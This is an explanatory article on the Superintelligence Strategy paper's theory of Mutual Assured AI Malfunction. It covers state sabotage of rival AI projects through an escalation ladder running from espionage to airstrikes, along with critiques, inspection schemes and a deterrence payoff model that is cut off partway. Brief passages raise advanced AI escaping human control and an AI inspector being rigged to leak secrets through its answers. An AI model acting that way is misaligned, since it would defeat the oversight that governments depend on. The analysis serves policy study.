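# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: sabotage as deterrent and fallback in the Superintelligence Strategy paper

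## What did the Superintelligence Strategy paper propose?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the theory that if one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), rival states would disable the project before it succeeded. They might hack it, tamper with it covertly or, at the extreme, bomb the datacenters that house the chips used to train and run its AI. The threat of sabotage could deter governments from starting such a project, since they would expect it to fail. The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither the United States nor the Soviet Union dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return.

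In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as part of a broader plan for national security. They regard MAIM as both a description of the situation the leading AI powers are already in and a basis for policy, and they deny that they are advocating attacks. They argue that states will threaten sabotage to protect their own survival, whatever anyone recommends, so governments need to keep the resulting standoff stable.

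### The authors and the text

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks was director of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. Eric Schmidt had been Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and later chaired a commission that advised the US government on AI and national security. Alexandr Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers.

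Wang's position has changed the most since then. In 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, and Wang stopped running the company but kept a seat on its board. He now leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg e virou peça-chave* (2026), and Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, gives his title as chief AI officer. His work running a corporate effort to build very advanced AI does not contradict the paper, which objects to a state's bid for sole control and not to AI development as such, though a foreign intelligence service might find it hard to tell the two apart. Kovac (2026), in *Ex-Google CEO’s Relativity Space selected for upcoming NASA Mars orbiter mission*, describes the launch company Relativity Space as Schmidt's. Hendrycks has continued to defend the argument, most fully in *AI Deterrence Is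 Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics.

Hendrycks and colleagues posted "Superintelligence Strategy", subtitled "Expert Version", on the preprint server arXiv on 7 March 2025 and revised it on 14 April 2025. They argue from historical parallels and the incentives of states, without a formal model or an experiment, so their case depends on how plausible each step is.

### What a state would be racing for

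Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence could arrive quickly once AI systems take over AI research. They use the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research and development, in which each generation of AIs designs the next. A laboratory whose human researchers use AI to write code or suggest experiments has not reached this point, because people still direct the work and set its pace.

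Their illustration starts with a single AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. Because software is easy to copy, the developer could make 10,000 copies, which together would do a million researcher-years of work each calendar year (10,000 × 100). Progress would speed up by far less than that, since research also depends on experiments, which need chips, electricity and time. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into one year. If the gains did not soon level off, the recursion could turn into an intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in capability that humans could no longer follow.

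The speed is itself a danger, because people need time to notice that a system is misbehaving and work out why. At ten times the ordinary pace of progress, a safety problem that would normally take two years to understand would need an answer in about ten weeks. Developers who feared losing a race would be tempted to continue without one. Hendrycks and colleagues compare humans trying to contain the resulting system to three-year-olds trying to contain an adult, and warn that there might be no second attempt.

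If the developer instead keeps control, the state behind the project might hold a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that it could subject all other states to its will, including nuclear powers. Nuclear missiles ordinarily protect even a weak state from conquest, so such a monopoly would require superintelligence to provide a way around them, for instance by locating every missile submarine or intercepting missiles reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues see superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military invention, and they compare a state that alone has it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Nobody has shown that superintelligence would give a state this monopoly, but MAIM only requires rival governments to think the prospect likely and close enough to be worth a fight.

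### The ideas behind the nuclear comparison

Deterrence discourages an act by changing what someone expects to follow from it. Deterrence by punishment does this by threatening retaliation. The standard example is mutual assured destruction (MAD). Both superpowers kept so many missiles in submarines and protected silos that no surprise attack could destroy them all, and whichever side struck first would have lost its own cities soon afterwards. MAD would not have stopped the first missiles from landing, so whatever deterrent effect it had came from fear of retaliation.

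Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. During the Cold War, Switzerland prepared bridges and tunnels for demolition to stall an invading army in the mountains. It could not devastate an invader's homeland, but it did not need to as long as an invasion looked unlikely to succeed.

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, before any attack by that rival is imminent. In 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad because Israel's government feared that Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons at the time, would eventually use the reactor to make them. Strategists usually distinguish this from a preemptive attack, which responds to an attack that seems imminent. Writers on MAIM use the terms less strictly. The abstract of Superintelligence Strategy describes states engaging in preventive sabotage, whereas Hendrycks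 and Khoja describe states threatening to preemptively sabotage projects they perceive as imminent threats. The choice of word affects how early a state would feel entitled to act. A state acting preventively might sabotage a datacenter still under construction, while one acting preemptively would wait for signs that superintelligence was near.

MAIM looks less like MAD than its name suggests. "Superintelligence Strategy" describes "maiming" a rival's AI project by means that range from covert tampering to a missile strike. Such an attack works mainly by wrecking what the rival wants, so it is a form of denial carried out through preventive attack. It may also punish the rival, since a large datacenter costs billions of dollars to replace.

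This difference affects how believable the threat is. A country that has already suffered a nuclear attack gains little by destroying its attacker, and strategists worried for decades about whether anyone would give the order. A country that disables a rival's AI project removes a danger to itself, so it has a clear motive to follow through. But it is harder to know when to act. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, while a research program approaching superintelligence may look from outside much like one that is not, and the country has to sabotage it before any harm has occurred.

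### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

MAIM is the first part of the strategy, deterrence, which concerns how superpowers behave toward one another. Besides the threat of sabotage, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend measures to keep a crisis under control: a clearly communicated escalation ladder (an ordered list of hostile steps, each more severe than the last), datacenters far from population centers, and more transparency about what happens inside them.

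Terrorists call for a different approach. A group with no datacenters of its own has no project for anyone to sabotage, and it may not care about retaliation. Nonproliferation, the second part, therefore aims to keep dangerous AI out of such hands altogether, with methods that Hendrycks and colleagues adapt from the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons:

- Governments would keep track of high-end AI chips and stop smuggling, much as they account for the fissile material that goes into nuclear weapons.
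- Developers and governments would protect the weights of the most capable models. Weights are the numerical values that a model acquires in training, and anyone who steals a copy can run the model without having paid to develop it.
- AI companies would build in safeguards that detect and block malicious use. The model here is the DNA-synthesis company that screens its orders for known pathogens.

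The third part, competitiveness, is about a state's own strength. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that armed forces adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully bring AI into command and control. They want the United States to manufacture advanced chips at home, because so much of the supply comes from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. They also call for laws to constrain AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and for measures to preserve political stability as automation spreads.

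McKay summarized the paper as holding that deterrence through sabotage is the only way to keep the race in check. That fairly describes how the authors expect superpowers to restrain one another, but much of the plan deals with other problems, and its parts affect one another. An inventory of chips drawn up to thwart terrorists would also help governments work out where a very large AI project could be under way, which makes deterrence easier. Competitiveness may make deterrence harder, because a state that builds more datacenters and better models for ordinary economic reasons also acquires much of what it would need for a bid for monopoly, and its rivals can see this. The authors respond that states should distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable uses of AI. Much of the plan therefore depends on whether anyone can draw that distinction from outside.

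### The strategies that the authors reject

Hendrycks and colleagues compare their plan with three others. One is a hands-off strategy, whose supporters want no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. They would require no tests for weapons-related capabilities, allow chip sales to anyone who can pay and let companies publish the weights of advanced models. They argue that restrictions would slow American companies and let China win, and that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly dismiss this strategy as neither credible nor coherent from a national-security standpoint. Their reason appears in their discussion of terrorism, where they argue that widely available AI with the skills of an expert hacker or virologist would make it easier for people who lack those skills to cause a catastrophe.

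A voluntary moratorium would halt AI development, either immediately or when tests revealed a hazardous capability such as hacking or autonomous operation. Superintelligence Strategy objects that militaries want these very capabilities, so a positive test might prompt a government to speed up. It argues that a treaty would not solve the problem, because states have no adequate, agreed way to verify what a rival's AI facilities are doing. Each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would continue its own development.

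This objection is also a problem for MAIM, because a state that cannot tell whether its rival is breaking a moratorium may also struggle to tell whether its rival is making a bid for monopoly. MAIM requires less certainty, since a saboteur needs only enough suspicion to justify an attack, while a government that signs a moratorium has to be confident that nobody is cheating. But states that act on suspicion will sometimes attack the wrong target, and the authors' interest in transparency suggests that they see this problem.

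The remaining alternative is to win the race. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had proposed a government program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues picture the result as a compound in the American desert into which the government channels chips and leading researchers, with superintelligence and a strategic monopoly as the declared goal. A project announced as a national goal would lack the secrecy of the original Manhattan Project. Satellites would easily find the compound, and it would be vulnerable to attack. They argue that China would try to stop the project rather than wait to receive American orders or suffer the effects of an American accident.

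### The argument in premises

The objection to a monopoly contains the whole case for MAIM in miniature. Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A state that builds superintelligence and loses control of it threatens everyone.
2. A state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it threatens everyone else.
3. Other states can detect such a project and disable it.
4. The state that runs the project cannot protect it.
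5. Rivals will therefore disable a bid for monopoly, and no state should attempt one.

In its plain-language summary, AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, the Center for AI Safety argues that rivals have a motive for sabotage because they are in danger whether a state keeps control of its superintelligence or loses it. A rival does not have to judge how good the other side's safety engineering is, because better engineering only replaces the risk of an accident with the risk of domination. Not every country has to feel threatened. A close ally of the leading state might accept its monopoly, but the argument still holds if one hostile power with the means of sabotage does not. The argument does assume that the project will work, since a government that expects its rival's program to stall has no reason to attack it.

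The claims about detection and protection, by contrast, concern satellites, spies, computer networks and fortified buildings. They can be true one year and false a few years later, as states learn to hide their projects or harden them against attack.

The premises also do not fully establish the conclusion. A rival with a motive and the means for sabotage might still hold back if it feared war with a nuclear-armed state more than it feared that state's AI. And the advice not to attempt a monopoly will only persuade leaders who expect sabotage and would rather give up the monopoly than risk being attacked. The following sections test these premises, beginning with the forms of attack the paper describes.

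## How is the escalation ladder meant to work?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of five increasingly severe measures a state can take to stop a rival's AI project: espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, kinetic attacks (which use physical force, such as missiles) and broader hostilities. The idea comes from nuclear strategy. In 1965 the American strategist Herman Kahn published a ladder of 44 rungs leading from a political crisis to all-out nuclear war. He separated groups of rungs with thresholds that both sides recognize and hesitate to cross, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon.

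The AI ladder is much shorter, but each rung also crosses a threshold:

| Rung | What it aims at | How visible it is | Threshold it crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Knowledge of the rival's project | Hidden, if it succeeds | Entering a rival's networks or recruiting its staff |
| Covert sabotage | The training of the AI, or the supply of chips | The victim may see poor results without knowing why | From watching to damaging |
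| Overt cyberattack | The running of the datacenter, including its power and cooling | Obvious to the victim, who may still have to work out who did it | From deniable damage to open hostility |
| Kinetic attack | Datacenters or power plants | Obvious to everyone | From computer code to armed force |
| Broader hostilities | Things the rival values outside AI | Obvious to everyone | From a dispute over AI to a general conflict |

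### From spying to open conflict

Through espionage, a government can gather evidence of whether a rival is making a bid for monopoly and learn where an attack would do the most harm. Hendrycks (2025) argued in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), the post that announced the paper on the forum LessWrong, that a secret American project would be hard to seal off. Many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival nations, and many others would fail to get a security clearance. Governments routinely spy on each other and usually respond with expulsions or prosecutions, so this rung carries little risk of war by itself. However, a hacker who breaks into a network to read files can often damage them as well, so a developer who finds an intruder may not know whether the intruder came to spy or to sabotage.

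Covert sabotage slows the project without revealing that anyone has attacked it. An insider or a hacker might interfere with training so that the model performs badly. Large training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the developer may blame a bug. Superintelligence Strategy compares this with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant before security researchers discovered it in 2010. Secrecy lets the victim's government avoid a public confrontation, but an attack that nobody notices may not deter anyone.

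An overt cyberattack gives up that secrecy for more force. The attacker disrupts the datacenter directly, for example through its cooling or electricity supply, and the operators see at once that something is wrong. The attack can also show the victim that a rival is willing to act. If it hits a power plant that also supplies homes and hospitals, it may affect people who have nothing to do with AI.

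In a kinetic attack, a state uses armed force on a rival's territory. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that some leaders may consider this if cyberattacks fail, reasoning that it would be worse to let one country risk dominating or destroying the world. But they call kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary". A missile strike would put much more pressure on the victim to retaliate than a failed training run would, because the victim's government could not hide the strike from its public or treat it as an accident.

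The top rung is broader hostilities. A state might threaten a rival's assets unrelated to AI, or move up the escalation ladders that already exist between military rivals, including nuclear ones. The lower forms of sabotage deter by denial, while threats to a rival's other assets deter by punishment, since the AI project could survive but the harm to its government could outweigh the project's benefits. This makes the top rung useful against a datacenter that nobody can reach. It also returns the dispute to the nuclear standoff that MAIM was supposed to exist alongside.

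### Why each rung is a fallback

At every stage short of general war, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a stronger measure that states may turn to if milder ones prove too weak. Spying can reveal a rival's bid for monopoly but cannot stop it, so a state may next tamper quietly with the rival's project. If that does not slow the project enough, the state can openly attack its computers, and if engineers restore them, it can consider missile strikes.

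The escalation ladder makes the theory harder to refute, because a critic who shows that hackers could not stop a large AI project has not shown that nothing could. But if cyberattacks work badly, the deterrent depends more on missiles. The claim that kinetic attacks are likely unnecessary therefore rests on a prediction that cyberattacks will work well. One commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* rejected that prediction, arguing that cyberattacks cannot reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks and that there are dozens of major datacenter campuses. If the commenter is right, a determined government would soon resort to kinetic attacks.

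The ladder ranks attacks by severity, but a government can skip rungs, and is more likely to do so in a fast crisis than a slow one. Climbing one rung at a time means trying a measure, finding out whether it worked and then deciding what to do next, which could take months. At the tenfold pace that an intelligence recursion might reach, a rival would make almost a year of progress in five weeks. A government that expected this might skip the milder measures because it would not have time to find out whether they had worked.

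The victim can also choose to escalate. Another commenter on the launch post, who works on policy in Washington, pointed out that national security officials have already said they would accept a military response to some cyberattacks. A state that stops at an overt cyberattack, believing this falls short of armed force, could therefore face a missile strike in response. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a critic of MAIM describes the ladder as "perilous but structured". It is structured only if both governments rank the steps the same way and recognize which step the other has taken.

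Hendrycks and colleagues seem to see this difficulty. They separate "tame" technical problems, which have clear boundaries and tests of success, from "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and change as people try to solve them. They class preparing cyberattacks on AI datacenters as a tame problem. Defining escalation thresholds, signaling intent, and adapting verification as AI changes are wicked problems.

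### The comparison with the ABM Treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues use the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty as their precedent for keeping MAIM stable. In that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses against each other's long-range missiles. Each country was allowed two defended sites, which a 1974 protocol cut to one.

By promising not to defend their own people against missiles, the superpowers made it more certain that any attack would bring retaliation. A country with a good missile shield might strike first, destroy many of its enemy's missiles and expect to intercept the rest. The enemy would have reason to build more missiles, or to attack before the shield was ready.

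The AI equivalent of a missile shield would be a datacenter too well protected for rivals to disable. Hendrycks and colleagues think hardening a very large datacenter this much would be extremely expensive and unwise. They still worry about attempts, because even a rumor of one could convince a rival that it had to act soon. They therefore favor formal understandings that states will not build such fortifications. A reader of the launch post put it more bluntly, saying that China and the United States should deliberately leave their most advanced AI systems open to sabotage.

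The comparison with missile defense works best for buildings. Missile defenses needed large radars and launch sites, which satellites could photograph, and a major underground construction project would also be hard to conceal. Cybersecurity is much harder to observe, and it protects against many threats besides a superpower. A developer that improves it to keep terrorists from stealing a model may also make sabotage by a foreign government more difficult.

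*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* contains a partial answer. Hendrycks uses a scale of security levels on which SL5 means protection that can withstand even the most capable states. He considers SL5 a daunting goal and arguably much less important than SL3 or SL4, which he associates with stopping non-state attackers and insiders. A developer that followed this advice would keep out criminals and terrorists while remaining vulnerable to a superpower. But insiders are also one of the main routes for covert sabotage. A company that prevents its staff from stealing a model will probably make it harder for them to damage one, so protection against theft may not differ much from protection against sabotage.

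The ABM Treaty's end also suggests how a similar understanding could break down. The United States withdrew in 2002, mainly because it wanted defenses against smaller states with missiles. A government might likewise harden its datacenters against terrorists or a minor power, and its main rival would see only that they had become harder to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues say one advantage of MAIM is that it can work without lengthy treaty negotiations, as long as states recognize their situation. The ABM Treaty took about two and a half years to negotiate, so a formal limit on hardening would give up some of that advantage.

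### Measures for keeping a crisis small

Besides limits on hardening, Hendrycks and colleagues propose measures to prevent misunderstandings and to limit the damage if an attack happens. The first is to make the ladder known to all sides. Each government should know that its rivals are ready to sabotage a bid for monopoly, and that those rivals know it is ready to do the same. Suppose Chinese hackers shut down the power to an American datacenter. If Washington understood this as a limited move against one AI project, it could respond to that move alone. Otherwise, it might suspect that a wider attack on the power grid had begun.

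Governments rarely want to announce which secret operations they are prepared to carry out. A state that described its methods in detail would help its rival block them. It could instead announce the kinds of project that would provoke a response and the general order in which it would escalate, while keeping the methods secret. This would reduce the chance of a misunderstanding, but it would not help anyone identify an attack designed to look like a bug.

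A larger stock of cyberattacks would give governments more to try before they considered missiles, and some cyberattacks leave few signs of an intruder and cause little diplomatic trouble. In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues measure the capacity for MAIM in zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. Building this stock is the measure that most directly supports their hope of avoiding kinetic attacks. But a government that saves a zero-day for sabotage has to leave the flaw open, which exposes its own companies if they run the same software. Unlike a missile, a zero-day can also become useless as soon as the maker issues a repair, and the government holding it may have to guess whether the rest of its stock still works.

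Hendrycks and colleagues intend chip controls to keep chips from terrorists and reckless governments, whom a threat of sabotage might not deter. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* suggests methods such as detailed ownership records, physical inspections and round-the-clock monitoring of datacenters with cameras that reveal tampering. Hendrycks treats denying chips to powerful states as a separate idea, which he considers worth discussing but does not focus on. He expects the major powers to cooperate because each benefits when the others keep track of their own chips, just as the United States benefits when Russia keeps track of its fissile material.

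States would also need to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. Most datacenters do work that doesn't threaten foreign governments, such as answering customers' questions, and a rival that could not tell the difference might attack them all. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, rather than rely on spies alone. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which the United States, Russia and other countries allowed unarmed observation flights over their territory. Such flights can photograph a missile base but would not reveal what a datacenter's chips are computing. The threat of sabotage could also make governments less willing to accept inspections, since opening their datacenters would show a rival where to strike.

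AI-assisted inspections are meant to reduce that risk. A human inspector who examines a developer's code may remember valuable secrets or pass them on. An AI inspector could examine the code and commands inside the facility and report only whether the developer was complying with an agreed limit. That report could be a single bit, a yes-or-no answer. Even if someone rigged the inspector to leak secrets through its answers, daily inspections would reveal at most 365 bits a year, less than 50 characters of ordinary text. By comparison, a large model's weights fill many hundreds of gigabytes.

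A one-bit report protects secrets well, but it gives the other government very little to check. Both sides would have to trust that the inspector saw the whole facility, that nobody had altered the inspector, and that it could recognize a dangerous project. A mistaken "no" could trigger the attack that the inspection was supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this kind of inspection as speculative, and Hendrycks called for more technical work on it in the launch post.

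Joint off-switches would go further by giving rival states an agreed way to shut down a project that crossed a red line. A government that trusted the switch would have less reason to prepare a missile strike, and turning off a datacenter would do far less harm than destroying it. But if one state could use the switch alone, it might do so to gain a commercial advantage. If both had to agree, the state running the dangerous project could refuse, and its rival would have to fall back on sabotage. The switch could still be useful in a crisis that neither side wanted, for example if both governments feared that a developer was losing control of its AI.

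### Remote datacenters

During the Cold War, the superpowers put many of their missile silos far from large cities so that an attack on the silos would not have to hit the cities too. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same principle to AI and recommend that states build large datacenters in remote places. This is practical for training, since a model in training does not need to be near its eventual users, but less convenient for services that have to answer customers quickly. Remote siting could therefore help to separate the most worrying work from everyday services, which could stay closer to cities.

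However, anything that makes a strike less deadly also makes it easier to order. A government considering an attack on a datacenter in a city must expect large numbers of civilian deaths, international condemnation and a victim under great pressure to retaliate. It has much less reason to hold back if the datacenter stands alone in a desert. Hendrycks and his coauthors use the same vulnerability to argue against a Manhattan Project in the desert.

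The two positions in "Superintelligence Strategy" are consistent, because MAIM requires projects to be vulnerable. A threat to bomb an isolated building is more believable than a threat to bomb a city, so it may never have to be carried out. But the paper also aims to keep states from using missiles at all. Remote siting helps with that only if it discourages bids for monopoly more than it encourages attacks on projects that look like such bids.

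Building datacenters far from cities might still be worthwhile even if it made strikes more likely. Suppose that a strike on an urban datacenter would kill 1,000 people and a strike on a remote one would kill 20. Strikes would have to become more than 50 times as likely before remote siting increased the expected number of deaths at the datacenters themselves. That seems implausible, so the case for remote siting is strong if only those deaths are counted. The effect on the risk of a wider war is harder to judge. The victim might find it easier not to retaliate after a strike that killed few people. But each additional strike between nuclear powers would create another chance of escalation, and in a wider war the distance between the datacenter and the nearest city would no longer matter much.

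States also have little reason to build their datacenters away from cities unless their rivals do too. A government that feared sabotage could put its datacenters near cities because rivals would hesitate to strike them there. Even one that wanted to spare its citizens might wait for its rival to move first. Remote siting would be more stable as part of the same understanding as limits on hardening, since both require a government to leave its project exposed, expecting its rival to do the same.

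### Do the authors advocate attacks?

In an appendix of questions and answers, Hendrycks and colleagues say that they do not. A change in the wording of their executive summary fits this answer. In the text that Hendrycks posted at the launch in March 2025, as part of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, states seeking to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the April 2025 version, they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". The later wording refers to a threat of sabotage rather than the act, and it narrows the targets from "competing" projects, which could mean almost any foreign AI project, to those that endanger the balance of power.

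The change did not extend to the whole paper. The April abstract still describes a regime in which a bid for AI dominance "is met with preventive sabotage by rivals". In the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to "threaten or employ" preventive sabotage, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* refers only to the threat. The difference matters because a successful threat, unlike sabotage, leaves the rival's datacenter intact.

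The paper also recommends actions to states, as well as predicting what they will do. Hendrycks and colleagues summarize the deterrence part of their strategy as detecting and deterring destabilizing projects "with (cyber) espionage and sabotage", and they recommend that states improve their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Varun Krovi, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, described the paper as "a call to action". In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay published the week the paper launched, the three authors ask how the United States "might reasonably respond" if Beijing came close to superintelligence. By calling such a response reasonable, they go some way toward endorsing it.

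A LessWrong moderator who otherwise praised the launch post objected to this mixture. He felt the authors kept presenting outcomes they wanted as inevitable while also arguing for them, as if trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. The objection has some merit, because a government that reads that its rivals will certainly sabotage its AI may prepare to sabotage theirs. The authors could reply that governments are more likely to blunder into a conflict if they have not thought the danger through.

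Other commenters compared the paper with a 2023 article in TIME by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone. He wanted an international ban on large training runs and argued that states should be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike. One commenter thought this was not very different from the escalation ladder, except that Yudkowsky had not described the intermediate steps. Another difference is that Yudkowsky wanted force to be used to enforce an agreement, while in MAIM each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

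The denial is fair when applied to missiles. Someone can support nuclear deterrence without wanting a nuclear war, and Hendrycks and colleagues devote much of their discussion to avoiding kinetic attacks. It is less convincing for the lower rungs. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody uses the weapons, but the executive summary recommends that states protect themselves through "intelligence operations and targeted disruption". States would have to spy continually for MAIM to work, and disruption is a form of sabotage even when it causes no explosion.

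## Would the threat of sabotage deter a determined state?

A government considering a bid for monopoly might hold back because it expected rivals to wreck the project, or because it feared a punishment that outweighed the gains. Hendrycks and colleagues use language that fits both. Superintelligence Strategy refers in its conclusion to a "retaliatory response" from rivals, which suggests punishment. But in a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and say it does not depend on retaliation or on attribution (identifying who carried out an attack).

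The later description fits the theory better, because a saboteur under MAIM acts before its rival's AI has done any harm. The language of preemption had also been there from the start, since the same authors' TIME essay of March 2025 refers to "the threat of preemptive sabotage".

A threat of nuclear retaliation can deter even if it might be a bluff, because the punishment would be so terrible. But to deter a state by threatening to sabotage its AI project, rivals have to convince it that the attack would probably work.

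Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to keep Iran from developing nuclear weapons, but the comparison also shows the limits of preemption as a deterrent. Iran kept enriching uranium through more than a decade of sabotage that damaged its enrichment plants, which Israeli and American air strikes damaged further in June 2025. It accepted strict limits in 2015 in return for relief from economic sanctions. Attacking China or the United States would also be much more dangerous than attacking Iran, because both have nuclear weapons and Iran had none.

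### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney, who have both worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks the characteristics that made nuclear deterrence effective. Of the seven features of nuclear deterrence they list, they think MAIM clearly lacks four (a red line, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding), and they are unsure about the other three. The last column of the table gives an assessment of whether each doubt still applies if MAIM is a form of preemption.

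| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Doubt about MAIM | Does it count against preemption? |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is a clear red line | No single event in AI development calls for a response | Yes, because rivals have to decide when to act |
| The victim can see missiles coming | A state might hide its datacenters or what its AI can do | Yes, because rivals cannot sabotage a project they have not noticed |
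| The victim knows who attacked | AI could help an attacker pose as another country | Partly, because sabotage can stop a project without a known culprit |
| The ability to retaliate survives a first strike | Nobody knows what would survive an AI-enabled attack | Only if the racing state can disarm its rivals before they act |
| Retaliation is very likely to succeed | Sabotage might fail, or the developer might rebuild elsewhere | Yes, because preemption has no other way to stop the project |
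| Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves | Advanced AI might escape human control | No, it gives rivals another reason to act |
| Both sides understand the situation | Governments do not yet think in terms of MAIM | Yes, because a threat that nobody expects cannot deter |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their case rests on features of AI itself and that the parallel with MAD is a teaching aid, so nuclear deterrence is the wrong test. They add that MAD has worked even when its assumptions, such as rational leaders and arsenals that could survive a first strike, did not fully hold. MAIM also has the more modest aim of holding off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

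This reply works well against the doubts about retaliation, because a saboteur acts before anyone has attacked it and so doesn't need weapons that would survive a first strike. It also partly answers the doubt about attribution. A government might abandon a project because it expected sabotage, even if it didn't know whether the attacker would be China, Russia or another state. Mistaken attribution would still be dangerous, because the victim might retaliate against an innocent country.

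The remaining doubts are about whether rivals would notice the project, decide that it has gone too far and attack it successfully. Preemption depends on these steps at least as much as retaliation does. Successful sabotage may even be harder than nuclear retaliation, in which a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities. An attack that knocked out most of a country's datacenters might still leave enough for the project to continue.

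Deterrence is also hard to achieve unless both sides understand the threat. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), a paper about the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks), observes that "key stakeholders have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". Suppose that Chinese leaders regard an American project as a threat to their survival, while American leaders see it as ordinary commerce. The Americans will go ahead because they expect no attack, and the Chinese may then attack. If they do, the theory will have correctly predicted China's behavior, but the threat of sabotage will not have deterred the Americans.

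Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, raises a more fundamental objection to the nuclear comparison, arguing that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. The superpowers avoided war with each other because neither could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM would make the threat of striking first a permanent policy. A Cold War president who received an unclear warning could wait, since American submarines could still retaliate the next day. Under MAIM, a leader who waited might find that the rival had finished its superintelligence.

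Mazarr adds that a state could block any attack that came after it had superintelligence, which would give the racing state a reason to hurry and its rivals a reason to attack early. In an earlier commentary, he and two colleagues at RAND, the American research organization, warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on Cold War history, but they want to make American AI more resilient to disruption.

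Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come with any race to superintelligence, and that measures such as inspections and a known escalation ladder would reduce them. They have a point, because a frightened government would have a motive to strike early even if nobody had written about MAIM, but a threat can arise naturally and still be unstable. Mazarr also doubts that the motive will be so strong, since he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and at different times in different fields, with no single moment when one state gains absolute power.

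### The equal-cost objection

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 13 March 2025) argued that even a believable threat of attack might not deter a determined state from racing. The state would lose its program whether it halted or was attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the paper's central claim that halting AI development has "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack".

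A state that halts is certain to end up without superintelligence. If it races, sabotage by rivals may leave it in the same position, but it has at least some chance of winning. On this view, the threat of sabotage does little to deter the state, because the worst result of racing is roughly the same as the result of halting. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, similarly argued that a maiming attack would do too little harm to a dedicated rival to deter it.

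A state could show restraint without giving up its whole AI program, contrary to what the objection assumes. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to direct the threat at especially dangerous work such as an intelligence recursion, so a state that held back could keep its datacenters, sell AI services and use AI in its armed forces. A missile strike on those datacenters would end those permitted uses along with the dangerous project. The objection is strongest against the mildest forms of sabotage, such as a hacker spoiling a single training run, because the state then loses little more than the project it would have given up by holding back.

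### A model of the choice

A simple model, which is this reference's own illustration, shows how much depends on these costs. Let W be a state's payoff if it races undisturbed, M its payoff if it races and rivals maim its project, and R its payoff if it restrains itself. If p is the chance that rivals maim the project, the average payoff from racing is (1 − p)W + pM. The state races if this is greater than R. Rearranging, it races unless

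p exceeds (W − R)/(W − M).

The numbers in the table are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. The assumptions are that the state cares about its average payoff and would do best if nobody interfered.

| Case | W | M | R | Chance of maiming needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage is barely worse than restraint | 100 | −5 | 0 | About 95% |
| Sabotage brings severe further harm | 100 | −100 | 0 | 50% |
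| Restraint brings shared benefits | 100 | −5 | 40 | About 57% |
| Severe harm and shared benefits | 100 | −100 | 40 | 30% |

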